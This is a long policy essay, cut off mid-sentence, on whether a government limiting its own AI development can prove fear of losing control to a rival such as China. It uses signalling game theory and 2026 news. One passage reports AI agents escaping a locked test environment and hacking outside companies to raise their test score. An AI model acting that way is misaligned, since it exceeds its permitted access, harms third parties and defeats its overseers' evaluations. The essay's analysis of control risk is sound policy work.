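# Unilateral AI Restraint as a Signal of Fear, and the Risk That a Rival Exploits It

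## Why a government might limit its own AI, and why that is risky

Unilateral AI restraint is a government's decision to limit AI development in its own country without waiting for a rival to do the same. Supporters fear that developers could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and they hope that a rival with the same fear will follow once it sees that the fear is sincere. Opponents expect the rival to pull ahead. In 2026 the argument mostly concerned the United States and China, whose companies build the world's leading models.

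Suppose the US government comes to believe that AI could escape human control, tells the Chinese government so, and proposes that both countries slow down. The United States is ahead, so a slowdown by both would preserve its lead, and a slowdown by China alone would extend it. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that the warning is a trick to make China stop, even if it is honest, and further statements from Washington will not settle the matter. The United States might settle it by slowing down first, since a government that only wanted to win would be unlikely to put its lead at risk. But if Chinese officials turn out not to share the fear, the United States will have given China time to catch up.

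Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) covers two recent disclosures behind this fear. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its own model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its successors without much human oversight. In July its competitor OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), former US Treasury official Connor Martin explains the alarm by arguing that if models become more capable than the humans who design and train them, those humans have by definition lost the ability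 to impose their will. "By definition" is too strong, because people often direct others who are better at the work than they are, but a government can fear losing control without being certain that it will.

### What a government can limit

A self-imposed limit is a cap, pause or rule that a government places on its own country's AI development without waiting for a rival to do the same. The bluntest form is a pause, under which companies stop developing more capable models for a set time or until they meet some condition. A government could instead cap research computing, the total computing power that companies use for experiments and for AI systems that do AI research. Or it could forbid any single training run above a given size, while leaving smaller runs and all other research unrestricted. A training run is the computation that produces a model, often taking weeks or months on thousands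 of chips.

The 2026 debate added the word "pacing", which means running frontier research (work on the most capable models) below its maximum speed without stopping it. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a fatalism in the industry, the belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented and that an indefinite pause is therefore impractical. Pacing would slow research enough for safeguards to catch up. The same fatalism affects the argument between governments, because anyone who shares it will also think that a country that stops its own research only gives up being first.

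Companies have already restrained themselves on a small scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July breakout forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI was responding to its own accident and could end the pause whenever it liked. A government that limited every company in its territory would give up more and answer to more people. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the AI story, and AI shares fell in the week after industry leaders called for a slowdown in September.

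### Fearful and ambitious governments

Whether it makes sense for a government to limit its own AI depends on what it wants and what it believes about its rival. A simple model has two kinds of government. A fearful government is so worried about losing control of AI that it would rather both sides held back than race ahead alone. An ambitious government would rather race ahead alone. The numbers below are invented scores for how much each kind likes the four possible outcomes, with 4 the best.

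| Outcome | Score for a fearful government | Score for an ambitious government |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of government disagree only about the top two rows. Both want the rival to hold back, whatever they plan to do themselves. The rival therefore learns little from a request for mutual restraint, because an ambitious government has every reason to make the same request, in the same worried tone, and then keep racing.

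Now suppose two governments choose at the same time, and neither knows whether the other is fearful or ambitious. Trust, written t, is the probability that a government assigns to its rival being fearful. Assume that a fearful rival will hold back and an ambitious one will race. A fearful government can then expect a score of 4t + 1(1 − t) if it holds back and 3t + 2(1 − t) if it races, so holding back is better only if t is above one half. Two fearful governments will therefore race each other if each thinks the other is more likely to be ambitious than fearful, even though each would most like both to hold back.

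The threshold rises quickly if losing the race looks like a catastrophe. If the score for holding back alone drops from 1 to −5 and the other scores stay the same, holding back is better than racing only when 4t − 5(1 − t) > 3t + 2(1 − t), which means t must be above 7/8. A government can therefore sincerely fear AI, think it 80% likely that its rival does too, and still race.

Commentators in 2026 usually described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which strictly means that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That is true of two ambitious governments, and proof of fear could not help them because neither is afraid. Two fearful governments have an assurance problem. Martin's account of Anthropic and OpenAI uses the prisoner's dilemma label but reads more like an assurance problem, since neither company wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would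 not take advantage". The distinction matters because one side can supply assurance on its own.

The dilemma arises for governments that think loss of control is a serious possibility, but also think that AI that stays under control will bring great power to whoever has it first. A government certain that the next generation of AI would escape its control would gain nothing from a lead in building it, so it would stop building it regardless of what its rival did.

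### Why a statement of fear does not persuade

Cheap talk is a statement that any government could make without giving anything up, so it should barely change the listener's mind when the two sides' interests conflict. A costly signal is an action that is informative because a government with other aims would have to give up too much to copy it. Slowing one's own AI may be such a signal, since it gives up the lead that an ambitious government wants most.

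Chinese state media made almost exactly this argument about American companies in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a three-step plan for slowing the improvement of leading models, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI had broadly agreed. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the real motive was to keep control of the market. It argued that if a company truly believed frontier work should slow, "its behavior would match", and listed behaviour that did not. Anthropic was preparing a share sale that might raise $100 billion, and had signed computing deals that included $35 billion with one supplier, $45 billion with another and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. OpenAI had released a new flagship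 model only days before endorsing the slowdown.

The newspaper has its own reasons to discredit American firms, though David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused the companies of seeking rules that would favour them. The inference is weak because a company that wanted only market control and a frightened company that did not dare to slow down alone would both keep buying chips while calling for a general slowdown. A reader in Beijing cannot tell the two apart from their spending. Slowing down might distinguish them, but no company had done so.

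Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking during a May 2026 summit in Beijing, said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its AI lead. Bessent said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of that lead. His explanation implies that countries talk about safety when they are behind, whereas the Chinese analysts in the Global Times held that leading countries do so to keep their advantage. Each government can therefore explain the other's concern without assuming any fear of AI, and a government that is sincerely concerned has to overcome that suspicion.

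Bessent's remark also implies a rival theory of how to get cooperation. If American strength makes China negotiate, then giving up some of the lead to prove good faith would remove China's reason to do so. That could be right if China is ambitious and would bargain only under pressure. But the theory is a poor guide if China is afraid, because it might already want a slowdown and be waiting for evidence that the Americans want one too.

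### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state takes steps to protect itself that alarm another, which then takes steps that alarm the first. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict, because each can see what the other is building but not why.

AI development fits the pattern closely. Suppose the US government speeds up only because it fears a world in which China has the most powerful AI and nobody can check it. Chinese officials would see more data centres, better models and tighter limits on the chips they can buy, just as they would if America were seeking dominance. If they speed up in response, they confirm the fear that began the cycle. Amodei's essay shows how hard it is to send a clear message from inside such a cycle. In it he asked for a slower pace, but he also backed continued controls on exports of advanced chips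 to China and warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". Liang Huaixin, a Beijing researcher, told the Global Times that the demands were framed as AI safety but exposed a wish to preserve the American advantage. Asked about Amodei's view of a Chinese lead, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

In an ordinary arms race, the danger is what the other side might do with its weapons. With AI, hurried developers on either side may also lose control of their own systems, which could then spread to other countries. A fearful government therefore has two reasons to want the race to end. It also has more reason to doubt that stopping on its own will protect it, since the rival's laboratories would still be running and could lose control of a system.

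### The argument in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a public statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need the option to buy time. They said companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against being the only one to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which they said the world lacked, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

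The signatories know the companies from the inside, so they are good witnesses to the pressure on firms, but they are less authoritative on the pressure on countries. American politicians soon provided evidence of that pressure. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Johnson was open to independent auditors and transparency rules, and expected President Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another". He said the companies should slow down if they wanted to.

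Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the same position. At an event in early September, days before Amodei's essay appeared, he said that if China drew ahead of the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). He had expressed the same view in June (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On the day that Johnson spoke, Bessent told members of Congress that AI companies could "stop any time they want to" (*Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, KTRH, 2026).

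Bessent's sentence about nothing else mattering expresses the same judgment as the −5 in the earlier calculation. Anyone who scores a Chinese lead that low needs to be almost sure of China's intentions before holding back. The objection is serious, and people who take AI risk seriously can also raise it. But it assumes that one side will win the race and stay ahead, and that even a modest limit would make the United States lose. The second assumption depends on the size of the American lead, which analysts usually measure in months, and on how much of that lead a given limit would use up.

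The advice that companies may slow down if they wish is harder to defend. An equally deep slowdown across the American industry would help China as much or as little whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. A voluntary slowdown would also lose whatever signal a compulsory one might send about the American government, since Chinese officials would learn only about companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

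The White House was no more willing to slow AI development. Trump responded to the company heads within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to pace development, citing the race with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Beijing did not take up the idea either, so each government could point to the other's refusal as a reason for its own.

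### Limits on building and promises about use

The two governments reached some agreements that autumn, but these did not amount to restraint. When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September, they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another ChinaTechNews report. In November Bessent described a wider dialogue in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to the same site's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

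A government can promise not to misuse AI, for example by keeping humans in charge of important decisions, while still building more powerful systems as fast as it can. Such a promise requires little immediate sacrifice, and a leader can break it later with all the capability intact. Limiting development is a greater immediate sacrifice because the government loses time that it cannot recover, even if it later changes its mind and resumes work.

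Promises about use and limits on building also respond to different fears. A promise about use addresses what people might deliberately do with AI. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment were not carrying out anyone's plan to attack another company, and a pledge of good conduct by OpenAI's managers would not have stopped them. A government that fears such accidents is afraid of building the AI, so limiting what it builds is the natural way to show that fear.

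Incident alerts fall somewhere between. A government that tells its rival it nearly lost control of an AI system admits a weakness and perhaps reveals what its laboratories can do. An ambitious government would have good reason to hide such an incident, so the rival could learn more about the sender from a candid and damaging report than from a signature on the agreement.

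## When a self-imposed limit is evidence of fear

A candid accident report or a pause in research can be a costly signal. Political scientists first worked out what makes such signals convincing by studying leaders who want to look dangerous. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) asked how a leader can convince a rival that a threat to fight is real when a leader who was bluffing could make the same threat.

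Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal credible. One is to sink costs by spending money or effort immediately, for example by mobilising troops. The other is to tie their own hands by creating a penalty they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands brings a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic ruling out bluffing does not hold in every real case, and left the reason as a puzzle.

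A fearful government wants its rival to believe that it will hold back, but an ambitious government can pretend to be afraid. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal must be painful for a dishonest sender but need not be painful for an honest one. The pain of a limit is therefore not, by itself, evidence of fear if an ambitious government would find the limit equally painful.

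### How long a pause has to be

If a government pauses for x months, each month lowers its payoff by k_F points if it is fearful and k_A points if it is ambitious, on an invented scale like the one for the four outcomes above. If the rival believes that the pause is sincere, it will hold back too. The rival's restraint is worth B_F to a fearful government, which wanted both sides to slow down, and B_A to an ambitious one, which can start racing again while its rival stands still.

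A fearful government will pause only if the total cost, k_F times x, is less than B_F. An ambitious government will refuse to copy it only if k_A times x is more than B_A. Separation, the situation in which only the fearful government pauses, therefore requires

B_A/k_A < x < B_F/k_F

The pause must be long enough that a government that isn't afraid would lose more than it gained by faking fear, but short enough that a fearful government will still go through with it.

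Let k_F = 1, B_F = 6, k_A = 3 and B_A = 9. The lower bound is then 9/3 = 3 months and the upper bound is 6/1 = 6 months. If a month of delay lowers an ambitious government's payoff by only 1.2 points instead of 3, the lower bound rises to 9/1.2 = 7.5 months. That is above the upper bound, so no length of pause would be evidence of fear. The table gives each government's net gain from pausing if the rival believes the signal.

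| Length of pause | Fearful government | Ambitious government, k_A = 3 | Ambitious government, k_A = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | +4 | +3 | +6.6 |
| 4 months | +2 | −3 | +4.2 |
| 7 months | −1 | −12 | +0.6 |
| 8 months | −2 | −15 | −0.6 |

Any government would find a two-month pause worthwhile, so a rival learns nothing from it. If k_A is 3, only a fearful government would pause for four months. If k_A is 1.2, only a government faking fear would find a seven-month pause worthwhile, so a sensible rival would not take it as evidence of fear.

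A pause of some length can distinguish a fearful government from an ambitious one only if k_A/k_F is greater than B_A/B_F. In the example B_A/B_F is 1.5, so a month's delay has to hurt the ambitious government more than 1.5 times as much as the fearful one. Economists usually study an easier version of this problem. *Hidden Characteristics III*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which firms pay 18 to designers who have enough education and 9 to those who do not, and education costs a less able designer three times as much as an able one. Any educational requirement between about 2.5 and 4.2 units separates the two types. Both gain the same 9 from passing as able, so a difference in cost is enough. Governments in an AI race do not gain equally from being believed, because an ambitious government that passes as fearful gets exactly what it wanted, a rival that has stopped racing.

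No one can observe these numbers directly, and the rival's estimates are the ones that matter. If Chinese officials think an ambitious American government would accept a seven-month pause, a four-month pause will not persuade them, even if three months would have been enough to deter an impostor. Governments also do not come in exactly two kinds. Suppose that 80% of fearful governments and 20% of ambitious ones would accept a given pause. A rival whose trust, t, was 0.5 would raise it to 0.8 after seeing that pause. That is a large increase, but still less than the 7/8 that a government needed in the earlier example if it saw losing the race as a catastrophe. Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance also ties the size of a first step to what is at stake afterwards.

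### Four ways for a signal to be costly

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) extended Fearon's two kinds of cost to four, classified by when the government incurs the cost and whether the final amount depends on it keeping its word. The government incurs sunk costs up front and can't recover them. Tied-hands costs come later, and only if the government breaks its word. Instalment costs also come later, but the government incurs them either way. Reducible costs come up front, but the government can recover them by keeping its word.

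*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. The table pairs the brief's examples with forms the same costs could take in a pause.

| Kind of cost | CSET's example | A form it could take in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public commitment to test AI models | A president promises voters and allies that no company will train a larger model before a set date |
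| Sunk | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | Months of research that companies have already lost |
| Instalment | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres | Inspections that the government must fund every year |
| Reducible | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Refitting research data centres to serve customers, which pays off only if the limit lasts |

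Several of CSET's examples would be weak evidence of fear. A government that wants to win also wants AI that works, so it might build testing facilities and fund research on interpretable models even if it didn't care about reassuring a rival. In the notation above, k_A is close to zero or even negative for these measures. The same objection applies when a government points to its spending on AI safety, because its rival would have to know how much the government would have spent anyway.

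Signals in practice usually combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which costs money to build (a sunk cost) and more to maintain (an instalment cost). A pause also combines them. When a government announces a six-month pause, it has not yet lost any development time, so its rival is judging a promise to bear instalment costs. Quek notes that a sender may stop bearing such costs, in which case it needs another way to make its promise credible. By the fifth month, most of the cost is sunk, so the pause is better evidence than it was at the start.

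Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a territory, and that the threat had cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
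|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four types of cost, only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low level. For instalment costs, even the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been chance. Quek suggests that a sender who chooses a small cost may look unwilling to bear a large one. If the same is true of restraint, a token limit on AI could be a waste of effort. But the participants were members of the public judging a threat by an imaginary country, not a promise to hold back, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how officials in Beijing or Washington would react.

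Tying its hands looks like the best choice for a fearful government, because it is penalized only if it breaks its promise. Yoder explains why this works less well for reassurance than for threats. Voters may punish a leader who threatens a rival and backs down, but voters who distrust the rival have little reason to punish one who withdraws a promised concession. Experiments have found that leaders are penalized less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or not at all. American politics in 2026 fits this account. The Speaker of the House was arguing that a moratorium would give China the advantage, and a president who cut a pause short for that reason could expect some approval. Allies might object, but only those that America needed and that could go elsewhere would have much influence. The main evidence of fear that a pause can supply is therefore the time lost.

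### The case against sunk costs

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States is about to acquire AI that would let it impose its will on every other country. A rival that fears this may attack first. They ask how the United States could show that it would not abuse such power, and they argue that sunk costs cannot show this. They call not abusing the power "restraint", though it is a promise about how AI will be used rather than a limit on building it.

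In the model, a government is either restrained, meaning it would not abuse its power, or aggressive, meaning it would. If the rival is not reassured, it attacks, and either type of government loses c in the war. To reassure the rival, a government can incur a sunk cost m, which is the same for both types. Being believed to be restrained is worth c to a restrained government, because it avoids the war. It is worth V_D + c to an aggressive one, which also gains V_D later from dominating the rival.

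With c = 6 and V_D = 3, being believed is worth 6 to the restrained government and 9 to the aggressive one, as in the pause example. But now each unit of the signal takes 1 point from either government. The sunk cost would have to be above 9 to deter the aggressive government from signaling and below 6 to be worthwhile for the restrained one, which is impossible. Changing c or V_D does not help, because V_D + c is greater than c whenever domination has any value.

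Patell and Guest describe two further problems. A shift in power can make a state's current behaviour a poor guide to its future behaviour, since a state that cooperates while others can punish it may stop once they cannot. A sum of money that looks enormous today could also be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Yoder describes the first problem in the case of China in the early 2000s. China cooperated with American-led institutions, but it would have done so even if it hoped to overturn them later, because cooperation let its economy grow without provoking the United States. American observers could not tell whether China had such plans, and the United States hedged.

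Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains its overwhelming power. The rival refrains from attacking only if p is at most c/V_B, where c is what the rival would lose in a war now and V_B is what it would lose by being dominated. If domination would be twenty times as bad as a war now, the rival will tolerate at most a 5% chance of such a change, even if it is certain that today's government is sincere. Elections alone could push p above 5%.

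They are more hopeful about penalties that depend on how the government later behaves, such as escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets and keeps them if the government breaks its word. If the penalty is greater than V_D, even an aggressive government will keep its word. The rival then doesn't need to know what kind of government it faces, even though it has learned nothing about that.

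### Limits that reduce the power itself

Patell and Guest expressly exclude decisions not to build powerful AI in the first place, so their proof does not settle whether a pause can work. The proof depends on a limit being equally burdensome for both kinds of government. A pause probably would not be, because it gives up time in a race, and an ambitious government values its lead more than a fearful one does (k_A = 3 versus k_F = 1).

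The problem of shifting power is also less severe. A state with hidden ambitions normally finds cooperation attractive because its rivals leave it alone while it grows stronger, as China's growth in the early 2000s illustrates. But a pause in AI research interrupts that growth. Inflation does not help such a state either, because the state gives up months of lead, not money, and those months become more valuable as AI does.

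This answer works only if an ambitious government would have kept its lead by not pausing. In Patell and Guest's model it would not, because a rival that is not reassured attacks before the lead can be used. Suppose that a pause cuts V_D from 3 to 1.5 and that both kinds of government lose the same income. Being believed is now worth 7.5 to the aggressive government and still 6 to the restrained one, so the aggressive government is still more willing to pause. If the pause reduces V_D to zero, the two are equally willing, so the restrained government is never the more willing one.

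The argument against sunk costs applies to a crisis in which the rival is ready to attack, but not to an ordinary race. In 2026, failing to convince China meant that China would go on building AI. An ambitious American government could hope to stay ahead in that race and would be sorry to lose a month, so a pause can be informative. In a crisis, a pause could still calm the rival because America would have less power to abuse, but it would reassure the rival about America's strength, not its motives.

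An ambitious government could also profit from a pause by stopping for four months, waiting for the rival to wind down its own programme, and then resuming. Its gain depends on how long the rival takes to notice and recover. If the rival stayed fooled long enough for B_A to rise from 9 to 18, the shortest convincing pause would double from three months to six. Six months is the most the fearful government in the example would accept, so there would be no room between the two bounds. A rival that can quickly detect a return to racing, and quickly restart its own work, can trust a shorter pause.

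A change of government remains a problem. If Chinese officials were certain that the current American administration was fearful, but saw a 15% chance that its successor would be ambitious, their long-term trust in American restraint would be 0.85, again just below 7/8. A limit on building would at least leave the successor with a smaller lead, even if it cancelled the policy on its first day in office.

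### Why a fearful government may still race

The separation condition assumes that k_F is small, meaning that a frightened government does not much mind falling behind. This is reasonable if the government mainly fears its own laboratories, because pausing removes that danger. A government that fears AI built by anyone gains much less from pausing alone, and if its rival is less careful, the world may become more dangerous as the rival catches up.

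*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country's chance of causing a catastrophe rises with the power of its AI and falls as its safety research accumulates. One rule Gan tested caps the leader's monthly risk. If the follower keeps racing, the cap lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does. The cap slows the leader mostly towards the end, when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up with dangerous systems of its own. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for America and China, but they show that a government can have a safety reason for refusing to slow down.

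The model also gives such a government a reason to worry less. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so when the leader halts, the follower also slows and takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. A fearful leader therefore has some time to pause before the rival's AI becomes the greater danger.

The rival's AI affects signalling by raising k_F. If a fearful government loses 2 points instead of 1 for each month of pausing, the longest pause it will accept falls from six months to three, and the separating range in the example disappears. Yoder finds the same difficulty in reassurance generally. Honest governments hesitate to make themselves vulnerable, so they send only weak signals, which a dishonest government is also willing to send.

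Racing is therefore poor evidence of ambition. If one in five fearful governments would pause and no ambitious one would, a rival with t = 0.5 could be certain that a government was fearful after seeing it pause, but after seeing no pause it should lower t only to about 0.44. Chinese commentators who treated continued spending by American companies as proof of insincerity were making a much larger adjustment. American officials who took Beijing's refusal to slow down as a sign of what China wanted may have been doing the same. In September, Amodei combined a plea for a slower pace with a warning about a Chinese lead, a position that fits both someone who feared AI in general and trusted China with it less than America, and someone who wanted to win.

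### What else a rival might infer

A country that leads in AI has seen systems that its rival has not, so if it pauses, the rival may learn something about those systems as well as about the government. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30% chance that the next generation of AI would escape human control. They think an American government with evidence of this danger would have a 60% chance of pausing, and one without such evidence a 10% chance. After an American pause, they should raise their estimate of the danger to 72%. This could matter more than what they conclude about American motives, because a government convinced of the danger has its own reason to slow down. The leader would learn less from a pause by the country that is behind, because the leader has already passed the point where that country stopped.

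But when the evidence behind a pause is more frightening, a rival learns more about the danger and less about how the government would behave once the danger had passed, because a bad enough scare would stop even an ambitious government. OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke out in July, but nobody could sensibly have concluded that the company had lost interest in winning. A government that wanted to show its general attitude would do better to pause before an accident forced it to.

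The rival might also attribute the limit to something other than fear of AI escaping control. Yoder points out that the recipient of a reassuring signal often does not know which issue prompted it, and that a dishonest sender has reason to claim it was the one the recipient cares about. A government might slow down because of an electricity shortage, a fall in AI shares or public anger about lost jobs. In each case, an ambitious government would give up little by pausing, because it would have had to slow down anyway. A limit is easier to interpret if it applies while chips, power and money are all plentiful. CSET adds that several signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another. If Washington paused its own research while tightening controls on chip exports to China, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that it was trying to freeze its lead.

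The riskiest inference a rival could draw is that the leader has found something worth having. Patell and Guest raise this possibility for a measure much milder than a halt, closer congressional oversight of secret programmes to develop AI-derived weapons. The oversight is meant to reassure rivals, but they might take it as a sign that the weapons are coming and speed up their own work, or even attack. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because new oversight rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive breakthrough. A sudden halt to the country's most advanced research would be stronger evidence. A frightened rival might see it as a reason to stop, but an ambitious one could take it as proof that the next step was powerful and that nobody else was taking it.

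## How a rival can exploit a state that holds back

A rival can exploit another country's halt to its most advanced AI research in two ways. It can keep building until it catches up or pulls ahead, which takes only time and computing power, whatever the reason for the halt. It can also exploit the fear behind the halt, by demanding concessions in return for its own restraint or by racing on in the expectation that the frightened government will give way. The rival will try this only if it believes the other side is afraid, so a more convincing self-imposed limit also invites more pressure.

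### Catching up

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. A government can therefore use its lead for safety work only until the lead runs out.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that "lead" is too vague to show what the country would lose. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A model that scores higher on a test does not by itself produce drones, which also require minerals, energy, factories and trained engineers. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could not detect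 or recover from. This objection is useful for ordinary competition but weaker if AI systems take over most AI research, because a small lead in models could then quickly become a large lead in everything else.

A rival can also catch up by copying. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can train its models on the outputs of American ones, or steal algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A government that slows down therefore gives up less than it seems to, because it might have lost part of its lead anyway. Its companies also gain time to improve their security. A laboratory that has stopped produces less new work to steal, so the rival may slow too, as the follower in Gan's model did when the leader slowed.

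Secrecy makes it harder for a state to see that a rival is exploiting its restraint. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States lost little militarily because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. A state that gave up its main source of strength could not count on the same protection.

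### Pressure on a frightened government

Yoder distinguishes two situations, reassurance and coercive bargaining, in which states have opposite reasons to mislead a rival. In reassurance, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with the rival's, so that the rival will not take costly measures against it. In coercive bargaining, two states want the same thing, and each tries to look more willing to fight for it than it may be. A concession is a sign of compatible aims in reassurance, but in coercive bargaining it is a sign that the state will concede more.

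If the United States paused frontier research for four months, Chinese officials could interpret the pause differently depending on what they were unsure about beforehand. Those unsure whether America wanted to dominate China could take the pause as evidence that it did not. Those who already assumed the two countries were competing, and wondered only how badly America wanted to win, could conclude that it wanted to win less than its speeches suggested.

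Yoder gives three conditions for reassurance: the receiver must be uncertain about the sender's goals, the two sides' goals must not be too far apart, and the receiver must be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the sender. The third condition clearly holds in an AI race, since China can speed up and a fearful American government would suffer from it. The first is doubtful. Just after the Second World War, when Soviet aims were still unclear, Soviet leaders explained their conduct in Eastern Europe as insecurity and military necessity. By the 1960s both sides took the conflict for granted, and the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia to make its promise to defend Berlin more believable.

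Yoder sees a similar change in relations between the United States and China. China once played down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, but now openly stresses its willingness to fight for them. The Chinese officials responding to an American pause would therefore be used to bargaining. But two states can bargain over one issue while reassuring each other over another, and neither government has fully shown its preferences about the risk of losing control of AI.

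The early Chinese response leaned towards bargaining. In September 2026 the Global Times quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who opposed a moratorium were both anxious about Chinese progress and both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). A reader who accepted this account would see a call to slow down as a sign that the leader felt its position slipping, and would have good reason to press on. However, state media may not reflect what officials think in private, and the experts were responding to appeals from companies, because the US government had not slowed anything.

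Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Yoder's account suggests that a threat must come with a promise, because a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give way. A government could therefore both threaten and reassure a rival, as long as neither message undermined the other.

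Strong evidence of fear makes a government more believable, but it also lets a rival demand larger concessions. Suppose a fearful government scores mutual restraint at 2 and a race between the two countries at 0. To get mutual restraint instead of a race, it would accept any concession, such as looser controls on chip exports, that lowered its score by less than 2 points. If it proves that it dreads the race much more, and scores it at −6, the rival learns that it would give up as much as 8 points.

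A rival with the same fear can also exploit a state's restraint. It wants mutual restraint too, but it will get better terms if it looks willing to race, so it has a reason to hide its concern. Two fearful governments could each keep racing while waiting for the other to make concessions. If Beijing dismissed talk of losing control of AI, it might be unworried, or it might be hiding its concern to get better terms.

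A government is in the weakest position when it is so frightened of a race that it would rather hold back alone than take part. An ambitious rival that knew this could race without fearing a response. The frightened government might still be right to hold back for its own safety, but it could not expect the rival to do the same.

### When a rival would rather hold back too

Whether a rival wants to exploit restraint depends on its preferences. Game theorists describe the possibilities with two standard games, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance problem, usually called the stag hunt. That name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a less valuable hare alone.

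The tables below use the earlier scores for fearful and ambitious governments, with 2 subtracted from each. The score for holding back while the rival races is −L, where L is the loss from being exploited. Each cell lists the government's score first and the rival's second.

Two fearful governments play a stag hunt:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 2, 2 | −L, 1 |
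| **Government races** | 1, −L | 0, 0 |

Two ambitious governments play a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 1, 1 | −L, 2 |
| **Government races** | 2, −L | 0, 0 |

A fearful rival that sees a real and lasting limit scores 2 by copying it and 1 by racing, so it has no wish to exploit it. An ambitious rival scores 1 by copying and 2 by racing, so it will. For a government with trust t, the comparison made earlier now gives an expected score of 2t − L(1 − t) for holding back and t for racing. Holding back is at least as good when

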